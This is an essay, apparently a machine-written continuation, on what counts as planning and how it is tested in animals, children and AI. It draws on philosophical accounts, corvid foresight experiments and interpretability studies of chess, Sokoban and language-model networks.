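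Chess players already use tables like this on a small scale. For endgames with seven pieces or fewer, programmers have computed the outcome of every position by working backwards from the end of the game. A program with this table can play these endings perfectly without looking ahead. It is more natural to say that a person or program did the work in advance than that the table plans, though McDermott's argument might suggest that it does. The case resembles a warehouse robot carrying out an engineer's packing sequence.

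The table is too large to explain any real hour-long conversation, but its size doesn't answer the objection to the view that planning is nothing but behaviour. A system that doesn't use a giant table isn't necessarily planning, either. Akam's simulated agent looked like a planner because it had learned a few habits, and the network that Fang and Rajan examined seemed to cross open grids by working out an angle. Both systems fit easily into an ordinary computer.

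### Trying actions out on a model

If behaviour can't settle whether a system plans, perhaps the process behind it can. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that a thinking creature carries in its head a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out several actions, choose the best and respond to a situation before it arises. Craik's models are physical things that work like the original in the respects that matter. One of his examples is Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine with pulleys that reproduces the rise and fall of the sea but looks nothing like the sea. The machine predicts but doesn't plan, because it has no actions to try out.

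Dennett made a related distinction in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries actions in the world and repeats the ones that work. A Popperian creature tries them in its head first, so it can reject a bad action without suffering the consequences. The philosopher Karl Popper described this as letting its hypotheses die in its stead. The model-free robot is Skinnerian and the look-ahead robot is Popperian.

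According to *The Planning of Action as a Cognitive and Biological Phenomenon* (Gulz 1991), a planner does this trying-out by representing a goal and a starting situation, generating one or more partly ordered sets of instructions to itself for getting from the start to the goal, and accepting or rejecting the actions it has thought of. It does all this before acting on the plan, and it may never act on it.

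In one of Gulz's examples, a woman hurrying to catch the last bus finds the gate of the botanical garden locked. Going back would take too long, she has no money for a taxi, and it is too late to call on a friend. She decides to lean a bicycle against the wall, stand on it and somehow get over. She has a plan even though she hasn't worked out each movement of her arms and legs, because a plan organises behaviour only at some level of detail. Gulz also doesn't require a planner to be conscious of planning or able to describe its plan.

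Gulz distinguishes plans from routines, which are fixed sequences of actions that a particular situation triggers. The wasp Sphex, for example, drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold and goes inside to check the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and checks the burrow again, and she may repeat this many times.

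Gulz also distinguishes plans from ready-made programs. A program can contain branches and subgoals, so it can reach the same goal by different routes. For Gulz, it counts as a plan only if the creature generated and tested it before any attempt to carry it out. A creature that follows a program it inherited or learned ready-made isn't planning.

Since animals can't report their plans, Gulz looks for signs of planning in their behaviour. One is flexibility, or reaching the same end in different circumstances. She cites a "litmus test" from the psychologist John Anderson, which a system passes if it notices a conflict in a sequence of intended actions and reorders them before acting. Another sign is novelty, or organising actions in a way the creature hasn't used before. Hesitating at a decision point is also some evidence of planning.

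Gulz describes a chimpanzee trying to get into a fig tree from the limb of a nearby tree. It bounced on the limb and stood up at the top of the bounce, but couldn't reach. It then broke off most of the limb's branches, and the lighter limb rose. The chimpanzee bounced again and caught hold of the fig tree.

Gulz insists that novelty and flexibility are only signs of planning. A commuter may weigh up cycling, taking the bus and sharing a car, then take the bus as she often does. She has planned, but her behaviour shows nothing new. Someone can also follow a plan so rigidly that it looks like a routine. Chance can produce novelty without a plan, and a large set of independent if-then rules can produce flexible behaviour.

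Gulz ultimately asks whether planning is the most plausible explanation of the behaviour. Dennett's test is similar, but he holds that being a believer consists in being predictable in this way. Gulz treats the explanation's success as evidence that something happened inside the creature before it acted, though that evidence may mislead.

Gulz's signs of planning are harder to use on AI. A pause may only mean that the server is busy, and a sequence of steps that looks new may closely follow something in a language model's training text. But engineers can inspect a program's workings much more closely than Gulz could a chimpanzee's.

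### Learning from failure

A different approach looks at how a system acquires its abilities and whether it can correct them. *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, by Kasirzadeh and McGeer, builds on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea that intelligence consists of dispositions, or ways of behaving under certain conditions. Some dispositions, such as a vase's fragility, require no practice. People acquire habits, such as tying shoelaces, through practice and lose them through disuse. Skills such as mountaineering, the only dispositions Ryle called intelligent, also take practice, but a skilled climber keeps adapting to new conditions and learning from earlier attempts.

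Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that a chess program with fixed, hand-written rules has the same kind of disposition as the vase. An opponent who finds a winning strategy can use it again and again, because the program doesn't learn from losing. Systems that learn from rewards do acquire abilities through feedback. Unlike human abilities, these don't fade without practice, and engineers can copy them whole to another machine. However, simpler systems may fail when conditions differ only slightly from those in training. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether systems that learn from rewards can respond to reasons.

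The standard comes from work on intelligence and responsibility, and it gives odd results when applied to planning. It excludes a chess program that compares thousands of possible continuations, but counts the model-free robot as having at least a habit, even though that robot doesn't compare future outcomes. A system can plan, perhaps badly, without ever learning from failed plans.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids a single yes-or-no test. He describes agency along five dimensions, each of which comes in degrees:

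- Goal-directedness, in its minimal form, is the kind of predictability that Dennett describes. Bacteria and chess programs have it, but a pocket calculator doesn't.
- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without someone's prompting and to rely on what one has learned. ChatGPT does nothing until someone gives it a prompt.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a human intermediary.
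- Planning depends on how far ahead a system can predict, or make decisions that depend on one another.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons, which for Dung may require the ability to reflect on them.

A language model that gets a web browser therefore gains efficacy, but it doesn't necessarily plan any better.

Dung credits a system with minimal planning if it has learned to value something for what it leads to. The model-free robot qualifies because it learned to value opening the left door, which brings no reward in itself. The robot doesn't plan by Gulz's definition, because it never represents a route to the food. Treating planning as a matter of degree helps us compare how far ahead two systems plan, but it doesn't settle whether the robot plans a little or not at all.

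### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman is more interested in what happens after a decision. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that people make plans because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own future actions. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to visit her sister in York on Saturday. Her plan is partial, so she still has to work out the means, such as which train to take. It has to be consistent with her beliefs and other plans, so she can't also agree to have lunch in Bristol that day. She doesn't reconsider the visit every morning, though she would if her sister fell ill.

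A wish to visit York doesn't play this role. The woman could want to be in both York and Bristol on Saturday without making a mistake, but she can't sensibly plan to be in both. Her plan also determines what she has to think about next, so she compares trains to York and ignores options that don't fit with going there.

Bratman later worked with computer scientists on programs that plan under limits of time and memory, and the idea influenced a family of programs with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. Gulz makes a related complaint about classical AI planners. Their designers gave them a problem and nothing to do except plan, so the question of whether planning was worth the effort never arose.

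A typical searching chess program doesn't make plans in Bratman's sense. It may find an excellent sequence of eight moves and play the first one, but on its next turn it searches again and switches to any line that scores better. It may reuse some earlier calculations, but it isn't committed to the old sequence. This is usually an advantage in chess, but it would be a problem for an agent organising a conference over several weeks, which would have to keep the venue, the speakers' flights and the hotel bookings consistent.

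### Four systems, four standards

The table applies the standards to four systems. The chess programs have fixed rules and don't learn. The language agent writes a task list at the start of a job and keeps it in memory.

| System | Dennett: do goals and steps help to predict it? | Kasirzadeh and McGeer: does it have an ability that feedback can correct? | Craik and Gulz: does it try out actions on a model? | Bratman: does it have stable commitments that it fills in? |
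|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely: a simple rule predicts it just as well | No | No | No |
| Lookup-table chess player | Yes | No | No, it retrieves a move | No |
| Searching chess program | Yes | No | Yes | No, it decides afresh each turn |
| Language agent with a task list | Often | Partly: it acquired its abilities in training and may adjust during a task | Unclear from the list alone | Yes, if the list governs what it does later |

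The lookup-table player passes only Dennett's standard. Its opponent has good reason to expect strong moves, whatever produces them. Someone with a copy of the table could predict every move without mentioning goals, but Dennett could reply, as he did about the Martians, that the pattern is still there. The other standards exclude the player because it doesn't learn from losing, consider alternatives or commit to anything beyond the current move.

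The searching chess program fails two of the standards. Kasirzadeh and McGeer ask whether it changes after losing, which tests learning, and Bratman asks whether its decision carries over to the next turn, which tests perseverance. A program can fail both tests and still choose steps for their expected results. Craik and Gulz ask how it made the choice, which is what matters for planning. By their standard the program plans, even if it discards the plan a moment later.

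The language agent is the hardest to judge. Suppose it writes "find venue, book speakers, reserve hotel" before organising the conference. It may have compared several sequences and chosen this one, or reproduced a familiar one from its training text. Gulz would call the list a plan in the first case and a ready-made program in the second, although the words are the same.

It is easier to test whether the list governs the agent's later actions. Halfway through the job, an engineer could change "reserve hotel near the station" to "reserve hotel near the airport" and remove the old wording from the agent's history. If the agent still looks for a hotel near the station, and nothing else in its instructions points there, the list isn't guiding that choice. If it looks near the airport, it is following the list, but it may never have weighed any alternatives when it wrote the list.

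## How is foresight tested in animals and children, and can the tests be given to AI?

A raven can't explain why it kept a stone, and a three-year-old's explanation may be unreliable, so psychologists have to judge from behaviour whether either looks ahead. Someone testing an AI system without access to its code is in a similar position. After more than two decades of experiments, psychologists still disagree about which animals plan, if any do, but they have learned a lot about how a test can mislead.

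### The spoon test

The best-known test, the spoon test, is named after an Estonian children's story that the psychologist Endel Tulving retold. A girl dreams of a birthday party where the guests eat chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she hasn't brought a spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. In the test, as the 2025 review *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes it, an animal or child sees a problem, then has to collect the right tool from a different place and keep it for a later chance to use it.

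The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf, a critic of many animal studies, has argued for conditions that make the test harder to pass without foresight. The first trial matters most, because on later trials the animal may repeat what worked before. The problem should be new, so that the animal can't solve it by instinct or long practice. The animal should also choose after a delay or in another place, so that nothing in view prompts the right action.

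The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is that only humans can act for a need they don't yet feel. A shopper who has just eaten a large lunch can buy food for tomorrow, but according to the hypothesis an animal that isn't thirsty won't secure water for later. Bears that prepare for winter aren't counterexamples if they are just responding to signs that the season is changing.

Children seem to acquire some of this ability by about the age of four, when they can remember a problem from another room and choose something that will solve it. But the results depend heavily on what other objects they can choose. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which children saw a problem and then chose between two objects they had reason to value, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at chance, although they clearly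 remembered the problem. If the other object had been worthless, the same children could have passed by taking the one they liked best.

Most spoon tests also involve only one expected future, whereas foresight means representing several. A better test of this is whether a child prepares for two outcomes that can't both happen, for instance by holding a hand under each exit of a forked tube when a ball might drop from either. Children start to do this between the ages of about three and five.

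### Jays that stored breakfast

In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published an experiment with eight western scrub-jays, birds that hide food and come back for it. Yong (2008) describes it in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*. Each bird's cage had a room at either end. In the evenings the birds ate powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't store. They had no food overnight, and in the morning they spent two hours in one of the end rooms. They always got breakfast in one room and never in the other.

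After the jays had spent three mornings in each room, the researchers gave them whole pine nuts one evening, with trays of sand in both rooms for hiding the nuts. The jays stored about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast as in the other. The jays might only have linked that room with hunger, so Raby ran a second experiment in which one room always offered peanuts for breakfast and the other dog kibble. The jays tended to store in each room the food it didn't offer at breakfast.

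The jays had only one chance to store food, so they can't have learned the right choice by recovering earlier stores. But jays specialise in storing food, so the problem was hardly new to them. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that they may just tend to put each food where they haven't found it before. That would spread out their supplies and protect the food from thieves, without requiring the birds to think about the next day's breakfast.

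*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which the two explanations predict different choices. Over nine days, each bird visited three compartments in rotation while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. A compartment might offer peanuts on day 1, macadamias on day 4, peanuts on day 7 and, if the pattern continued, macadamias on day 10. A bird that was planning for day 10 should store peanuts there, while a bird that was evening out the food the compartment had offered so far should store macadamias.

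The six birds tested did neither. In the best-fitting model, which had a probability of 0.997, each bird had a favourite food and ignored the compartment. The planning account had a probability of 0.0014, mostly because of a single bird. This is weak evidence against planning, since one bird stored nothing, another stored a single nut, and the pattern may have been too complicated for them. A second, simpler experiment didn't support either explanation. Other researchers tested Canada jays and failed to repeat Raby's result.

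Some experiments address the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly. Researchers let jays eat their fill of one food, which temporarily lowers their appetite for it. The jays still stored that food if they were going to lack it later. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, counts this as clear evidence against the hypothesis, but adds that critics don't accept such results as proof of human-like foresight and that some of the results have failed to replicate. Amodio and colleagues point out that these jays stored food several times, so they may instead have learned, on finding their stores, which earlier choice had been useful.

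### Ravens, stones and bottle caps

Ravens store food too, but in the wild they don't habitually use tools and nobody has seen them barter. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) therefore used tools and bartering to test planning in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*. They taught ravens to open a box by dropping a stone into it, and to trade a bottle cap to an experimenter for food. Five birds took part, four in each task.

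In the main experiment, a raven saw either the box or the experimenter asking for a cap, but had nothing to offer. An hour later, in a different place, it could choose from a tray that held the useful item and three useless ones. Fifteen minutes later, it got a chance to use the item. The ravens chose the stone in 50 of 56 trials and the cap in 143 of 144. On each bird's first trial of each task, eight trials in all, the birds chose correctly every time and used the item in six.

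When Kabadayi and Osvath lengthened the delay to 17 hours, the ravens still chose and used the stone in about 89% of trials and the cap in about 96%. They also tested the ravens with a small piece of food added to the tray. The ravens always took the food if no useful item was available, but passed it up in about 73% of trials when there was one. Without the delay, they passed it up in 100% of trials. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the delay should have made no difference if the birds merely liked stones and caps.

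Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf replied that there were simpler explanations. The ravens had exchanged the cap for food 35 times before the test, and had also had a chance to learn that the other objects were useless. The ravens could have chosen the cap because it had become valuable to them, without representing any later exchange. In *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* (2019), Hampton denies that the experiment demonstrates planning. Osvath had acknowledged the same difficulty in earlier work with apes. In *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013), he and Tomas Persson wrote that after so much training, an ape might select an item because of past rewards and only later remember what to do with it.

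### Lind's simulated ravens

Lind (2018) tested this kind of explanation with a computer simulation in *What can associative learning do for planning?* Associative learning means learning which things and actions go together with reward. His simulated animals store two kinds of number. One, v, is the value of doing something in a given situation, such as taking a cap from a tray. The other, w, is the value that a thing or situation has acquired by leading to something good. After each action, the animal updates both:

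v ← v + α [ u′ + w′ − v ]

w ← w + α [ u′ + w′ − w ]

Here u′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, such as food, and w′ is the value it has acquired. Lind set the learning rate α to 0.2 and the value of the good food to 6. Over repeated exchanges, value spreads backwards from the food to the experimenter and then to the cap, as it did from the food to the door in the model-free robot's table.

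The animal then chooses each option with a probability proportional to eᵛ, so a higher value makes an option much more likely to be chosen, but not certain. If v starts at 1 for every object, and we ignore the small penalty that Lind attaches to each action, 35 rewarded exchanges raise the value of taking the cap to about 5.98. Five unrewarded attempts lower the value of taking a useless object to about 0.33. Faced with one cap and three useless objects, the animal would pick the cap about 99% of the time on the first test trial, which is close to the real ravens' rate across all trials.

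The small piece of food doesn't tempt such an animal much, because Lind gave it a value of only 2. He explains the effect of the delay by how often choosing the item led to food. By his count, every choice did so without a delay, but only every second choice did with one. The item's stored value therefore ended up higher without the delay, although the animal had no representation of how long it would have to wait.

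Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each experiment and through a 2006 study in which orangutans and bonobos saved tools for later. The simulation reproduced the main patterns, including the apes' lower scores, which makes sense because the apes had less training and no chance to learn beforehand which objects were useless. When Lind removed w, the simulated animals never learned to take the tool and increasingly chose the small reward. So associative learning can explain these results, but it has to be slightly richer than the simplest kind.

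In the simulation, Lind assumed that the animals could already handle objects and find their way around, and that they would not forget overnight what they had learned. He also had to guess how often the ravens had tried the useless objects and how much more they liked the better food. The simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones, perhaps because the real birds had a lifetime of experience with people and objects. The simulation matched the results least well for the last ape experiment, in which two new apes brought back the right tool in only 2 of 16 trials.

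Lind shows that the ravens could have passed without foresight, not that they lacked it. Part of the remaining dispute is about how to define planning. According to Lind, Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) defended their work in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* by defining flexible planning as making decisions about futures one can't currently perceive, in areas where one has no inborn tendency to get it right. Lind's simulated animals meet that definition, yet they can't imagine an outcome or compare two outcomes. This is a better reason to think the definition is too weak than to think the simulated animals plan.

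Lind's simulation did not extend to food storing, but Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) simulated it in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*. Their simulated jays have a memory of what they stored, where and how long ago, and variables for how hungry they are for each food. If a bird is hungry in a place where it could store food, its tendency to store food there slowly increases. This can explain why jays prefer to store food in the room where they got no breakfast, even if they have never retrieved food from it.

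This model reproduced the main findings of 28 experiments and did at least as well as a rival version that replayed past events to predict what would happen next. However, Brea and colleagues adjusted the model's settings separately for each experiment, and no single set of settings fit all 28 well. They conclude that the results can be explained without mental time travel, which leaves open whether real jays do it.

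### A harder test for crows

Taylor and Suddendorf later designed a test with Nicola Clayton, who had worked on the jay experiments, that both sides would find more convincing. In that study, Boeckle and colleagues trained New Caledonian crows to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser, so that all three tools had led to food. The crows then learned a routine with the tube. They saw it with food inside, chose from five objects in another compartment five minutes later, and got access to the tube ten minutes after that.

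In the test, the researchers kept the routine but replaced the tube with either the platform or the dispenser. A crow that relied on the tools' past value should have taken the stick, which had brought it the most food during the routine. Three of the four crows mostly chose the tool that fitted what they had just seen. They scored 9, 7 and 7 out of 10, where chance was 2. The fourth scored 3. Five other crows had dropped out during training, so the result shows only what some crows can do.

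Lind's explanation of the ravens doesn't work here, because no fixed ranking of the tools gives the right answer in both conditions. Another associative explanation might work, in which the crow remembers the platform and takes the stone because it associates the two, without expecting to see the platform again. Boeckle and colleagues don't completely rule out associative learning, and they suggest a control in which the experimenter removes or destroys the apparatus while the crow watches. A crow that was preparing to use the apparatus should then take the piece of apple on the tray instead of a tool. Like outcome revaluation, this control tests whether a choice depends on the result that supposedly motivates it.

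### Clever Hans and six principles

Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks AI researchers should learn from this kind of work. She proposed six principles for testing AI, with a horse as her main example. She presented them in a talk at a large machine-learning conference in 2025, in the essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, and again in a Quanta Magazine podcast, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

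Clever Hans became famous in Germany in 1904 for answering questions by tapping his hoof. He could apparently do arithmetic, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. Sceptics suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans also performed when the trainer was away, and an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. Removing the trainer did not rule out signals from whoever asked the questions in his place.

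The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Neither change should have mattered if he had been doing arithmetic. He was watching for a slight change in the questioner's expression and stopped tapping when he saw it. Pfungst couldn't suppress this change in his own face even when he tried.

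Mitchell's principles are:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. What looks like a smile on a monkey's face can be a sign of terror.
2. Doubt other people's hypotheses and your own, and design controls for other ways of producing the same behaviour, as Pfungst did.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust and carries over to new cases.
4. Investigate the mechanism behind a score as well as the score.
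5. Distinguish performance from competence, since a system can have an ability and fail a test for an unrelated reason.
6. Study the errors, and treat negative results as worth publishing.

The second principle can take years to apply. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original researchers challenged that result, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says such exchanges are rare in AI, where researchers often report a single accuracy figure and move on.

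### A spoon test for a language model

Unlike the ravens, a language model may well have been trained on descriptions of Tulving's spoon test, along with the published experiments and many stories about people packing for a journey. Even if the exact test isn't in its training text, the model may piece together an answer from similar tests, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. A model that picks a spoon for a pudding party may therefore have learned only that spoons and puddings go together.

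Experimenters could invent tools whose uses the model can learn only during the test, and make sure several have been useful before. Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis did something similar with puzzles about strings of letters. They rearranged the alphabet or replaced letters with other symbols, and told the solver the new order. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and the later GPT models they tested did substantially worse.

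A 17-hour delay is an obstacle for a raven but makes no difference to a language model that receives the same text afterwards. The text still describes the problem, so the model can consult it while choosing. An agent with a separate memory could be given a closer copy of the spoon test. It could come across a locked archive, make a short note, and lose the rest of its history. In its next job, it could keep one of five files, only one of which opens the archive. It would pass if it kept the right file and later used it to open the archive.

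AI is easier to test than ravens in one respect, because an experimenter can reset an agent to the same starting state and run its first trial a thousand times. Kabadayi and Osvath had eight first trials and could not get another from the same bird on the same task. The thousand runs all measure one system, though, so they are not equivalent to testing a thousand animals.

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is harder to test in a language model, because a language model doesn't get hungry or full. The nearest substitute might be a conflict between goals. Suppose an agent's present job is to free up disk space, and it has been told that its next job will require one of the large files. If it keeps the file, it is acting for a goal it isn't yet pursuing. But while the sated jay lacks the appetite it will have tomorrow, the agent already has a description of its future goal, and a critic could say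 that this makes it a present goal.

A designer could give an AI system something like an appetite, as Brea and colleagues did with the hunger variables of their simulated jays. Those jays behave as if they were providing for later hunger, but they rely on stored tendencies rather than looking ahead. Adding a drive therefore makes it possible to run the test, but does not make a pass more convincing evidence of foresight. Whether a variable in a program can count as a need depends on whether a system must have something at stake, which is a separate dispute.

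Spoon tests also require a body that can pick things up, so a subject may fail one despite having foresight. One of Kabadayi and Osvath's ravens missed the stone task because it was afraid of the box. Babies under about nine months don't search for hidden objects, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't understand that the objects still exist. Later researchers argued that the babies may forget to search or be unable to coordinate the movements. A test can also hide a language model's ability. Mitchell cites a 2024 study by Hu and Frank in which small models gave grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones, but did badly when asked to judge the sentences.

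Removing the body can also make the test too easy. A model that writes "I would take the stone" gives up nothing, unlike a raven that chooses the stone over food it could eat at once. An agent with room for only one file, or with a limited budget, would at least have to give up something it could use in its current task.

The control that Boeckle and colleagues suggest for crows would also work here. After the agent has seen the locked archive, the experimenter could tell it that someone has deleted the archive, and then offer the five files. An agent that still keeps the matching file is probably relying on an association between the file and the archive. An agent that switches to a file its present job needs has taken the change into account, but it may only be following a pattern from its training text, which contains many examples of people abandoning preparations when plans change.

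## Do neural networks plan internally before they act or write?

Researchers can test whether a network looks ahead or follows a learned rule that gives the same answers by recording its internal activity while it chooses, changing part of that activity, and running the same choice again. Some game-playing networks represent moves they have not made yet, and these representations affect what they do. Language models vary more. Some choose a rhyming word in advance and write towards it, while others rhyme equally well without doing so.

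### A chess network without its search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network without the search. The network chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers, and it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. Each layer has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can check whether the numbers for one square relate to a future move to that square.

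Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a smaller network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move loses a knight unless the rook move follows. If the network looks ahead, its activity on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, they altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced its activity on one square with that square's activity from the altered position, a method called activation patching. Patching the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size divides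 the odds by about 6.6, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head in layer 12 (a component that passes information between positions) often passed information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. They set just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights to zero, the one connecting these two squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18% or lower.

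Finally, they trained a probe to read the player's second move from the network's activity. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line, so it doesn't measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games.

Searching involves comparing lines of play as well as following one, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares them. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this with 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two first moves. Interfering with the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, so the later moves of both lines affect the choice. Cruz also found traces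 of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the traces were weak by then. Cruz concedes that these results might still reflect sophisticated pattern matching instead of true planning.

A network can also look ahead correctly and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still present in these puzzles. A probe could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, and cutting the same connection in layer 12 made the winning first move even less likely.

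The winning moves in these puzzles were mostly sacrifices, checks and captures, and in 68% of cases the network replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they changed the activity in a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

This makes failures harder to use as evidence. The robot in the hall could in principle compute that the spoiled food makes the left door worthless and still go left, just as Leela's network finds the winning move but plays a different one.

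### A Sokoban agent that revises its route

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. This is why researchers often use the game to study planning.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play Sokoban from rewards. Its training was model-free, and unlike MuZero, it has no separate part that predicts the next state and no search procedure. It has memory and performs three rounds of computation before each move. Earlier work found that networks of this design solve more levels when given extra time before the first move. Planning could explain this improvement, but so could other mechanisms.

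Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for evidence of each part separately.

For the first part, they trained probes on the network's memory, which holds 32 numbers per layer for every square of the board. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, if it ever would. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the numbers for that square, but both did far better than probes given the board itself. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the agent had moved any of the boxes.

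The evidence for evaluation consists mostly of examples. In some levels, the arrows first showed a short, blocked route for a box, then changed to a longer route that worked. In others, the agent reassigned a box to a different target. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five moves at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The predicted routes became more accurate over those rounds.

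To test whether the routes guide the agent, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short way and a long way to the same goal. Left alone, the agent takes the short way. Each possible answer of a probe corresponds to a list of 32 numbers, w, and adding w to the memory g for a square makes the probe more likely to give that answer:

g ← g + w

The researchers added the numbers for "never" to squares on the short route, and the numbers for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent then took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, against roughly 30% with numbers from untrained probes. They got the agent to push a box along the long route in 56% to 81% of attempts, against 4% to 32% with untrained probes. The arrows in the rest of the memory changed too, so the agent seems to have made a new plan around the altered squares.

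In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out how a Sokoban network of this general type plans. Certain parts of its memory represent pushing a box in a particular direction. The connections between them extend a route step by step and encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a world model that nobody built in. At an obstacle, the network stores negative values that spread back along the route, erase its last few steps and allow another route to form. This mechanism is much stronger evidence that the network evaluates its plans than suggestive pictures alone would be.

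The term "model-free" therefore describes only how the Sokoban network learned, and the trained network may still plan. Of the networks discussed here, it is the strongest candidate for planning in the full sense, although its world is very small.

### When is a future word a plan?

A language model writes one token at a time, but probes can often read a later word from its activity several tokens in advance. This alone doesn't show that the model is planning, because a probe could also read later numbers from the activity of a model that only counts in twos, without any plan.

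Hanna and Ameisen require two things before they credit a model with latent planning. First, an internal representation must cause the model to write a particular word or concept at least two tokens later, which they call forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write a lead-up that suits it, which they call backward planning because the model works back from its goal.

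Their example is a model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". If the model already represents "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing this representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, it meets the first condition. It probably doesn't meet the second, because it can predict "is" without knowing which city is the capital.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) propose two similar criteria that a partly automatic procedure can check. A feature meets the first, future-token encoding, if a token that the model goes on to write is among those whose probability the feature raises most.

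To test the second criterion, precursor influence, Nainani and colleagues subtract the feature from the model's activity at an early position and let the model continue writing. The next token and at least one token between it and the future token must change, and the future token must disappear from the text. If the feature matters only immediately before the word it promotes, they call this improvisation. They give no verdict if the word already appeared in the prompt or if removing the feature turns the output into nonsense.

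Precursor influence is easier to satisfy than Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, because removing a feature may change the words in between even if those words weren't preparing for the goal. Similarly, shouting at someone halfway through a sentence will probably change the rest of it, even if they hadn't planned it.

### A carrot, a rabbit and a habit

The best-known case of latent planning comes from a couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024, completed. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

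Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. If the model were improvising, it would write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only when it got to the last word. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" and no longer made the comparison with a starving animal. The researchers also traced the word "like" back to the "rabbit" features, which promoted features for making a comparison. The planned word therefore affected both the ending and the words leading up to it, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

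Lindsey and colleagues also added the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. In one poem about moonlight, the line mentioned a meadow before ending in "green". In the carrot poem, the same kind of intervention had no effect at positions other than the line break. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan.

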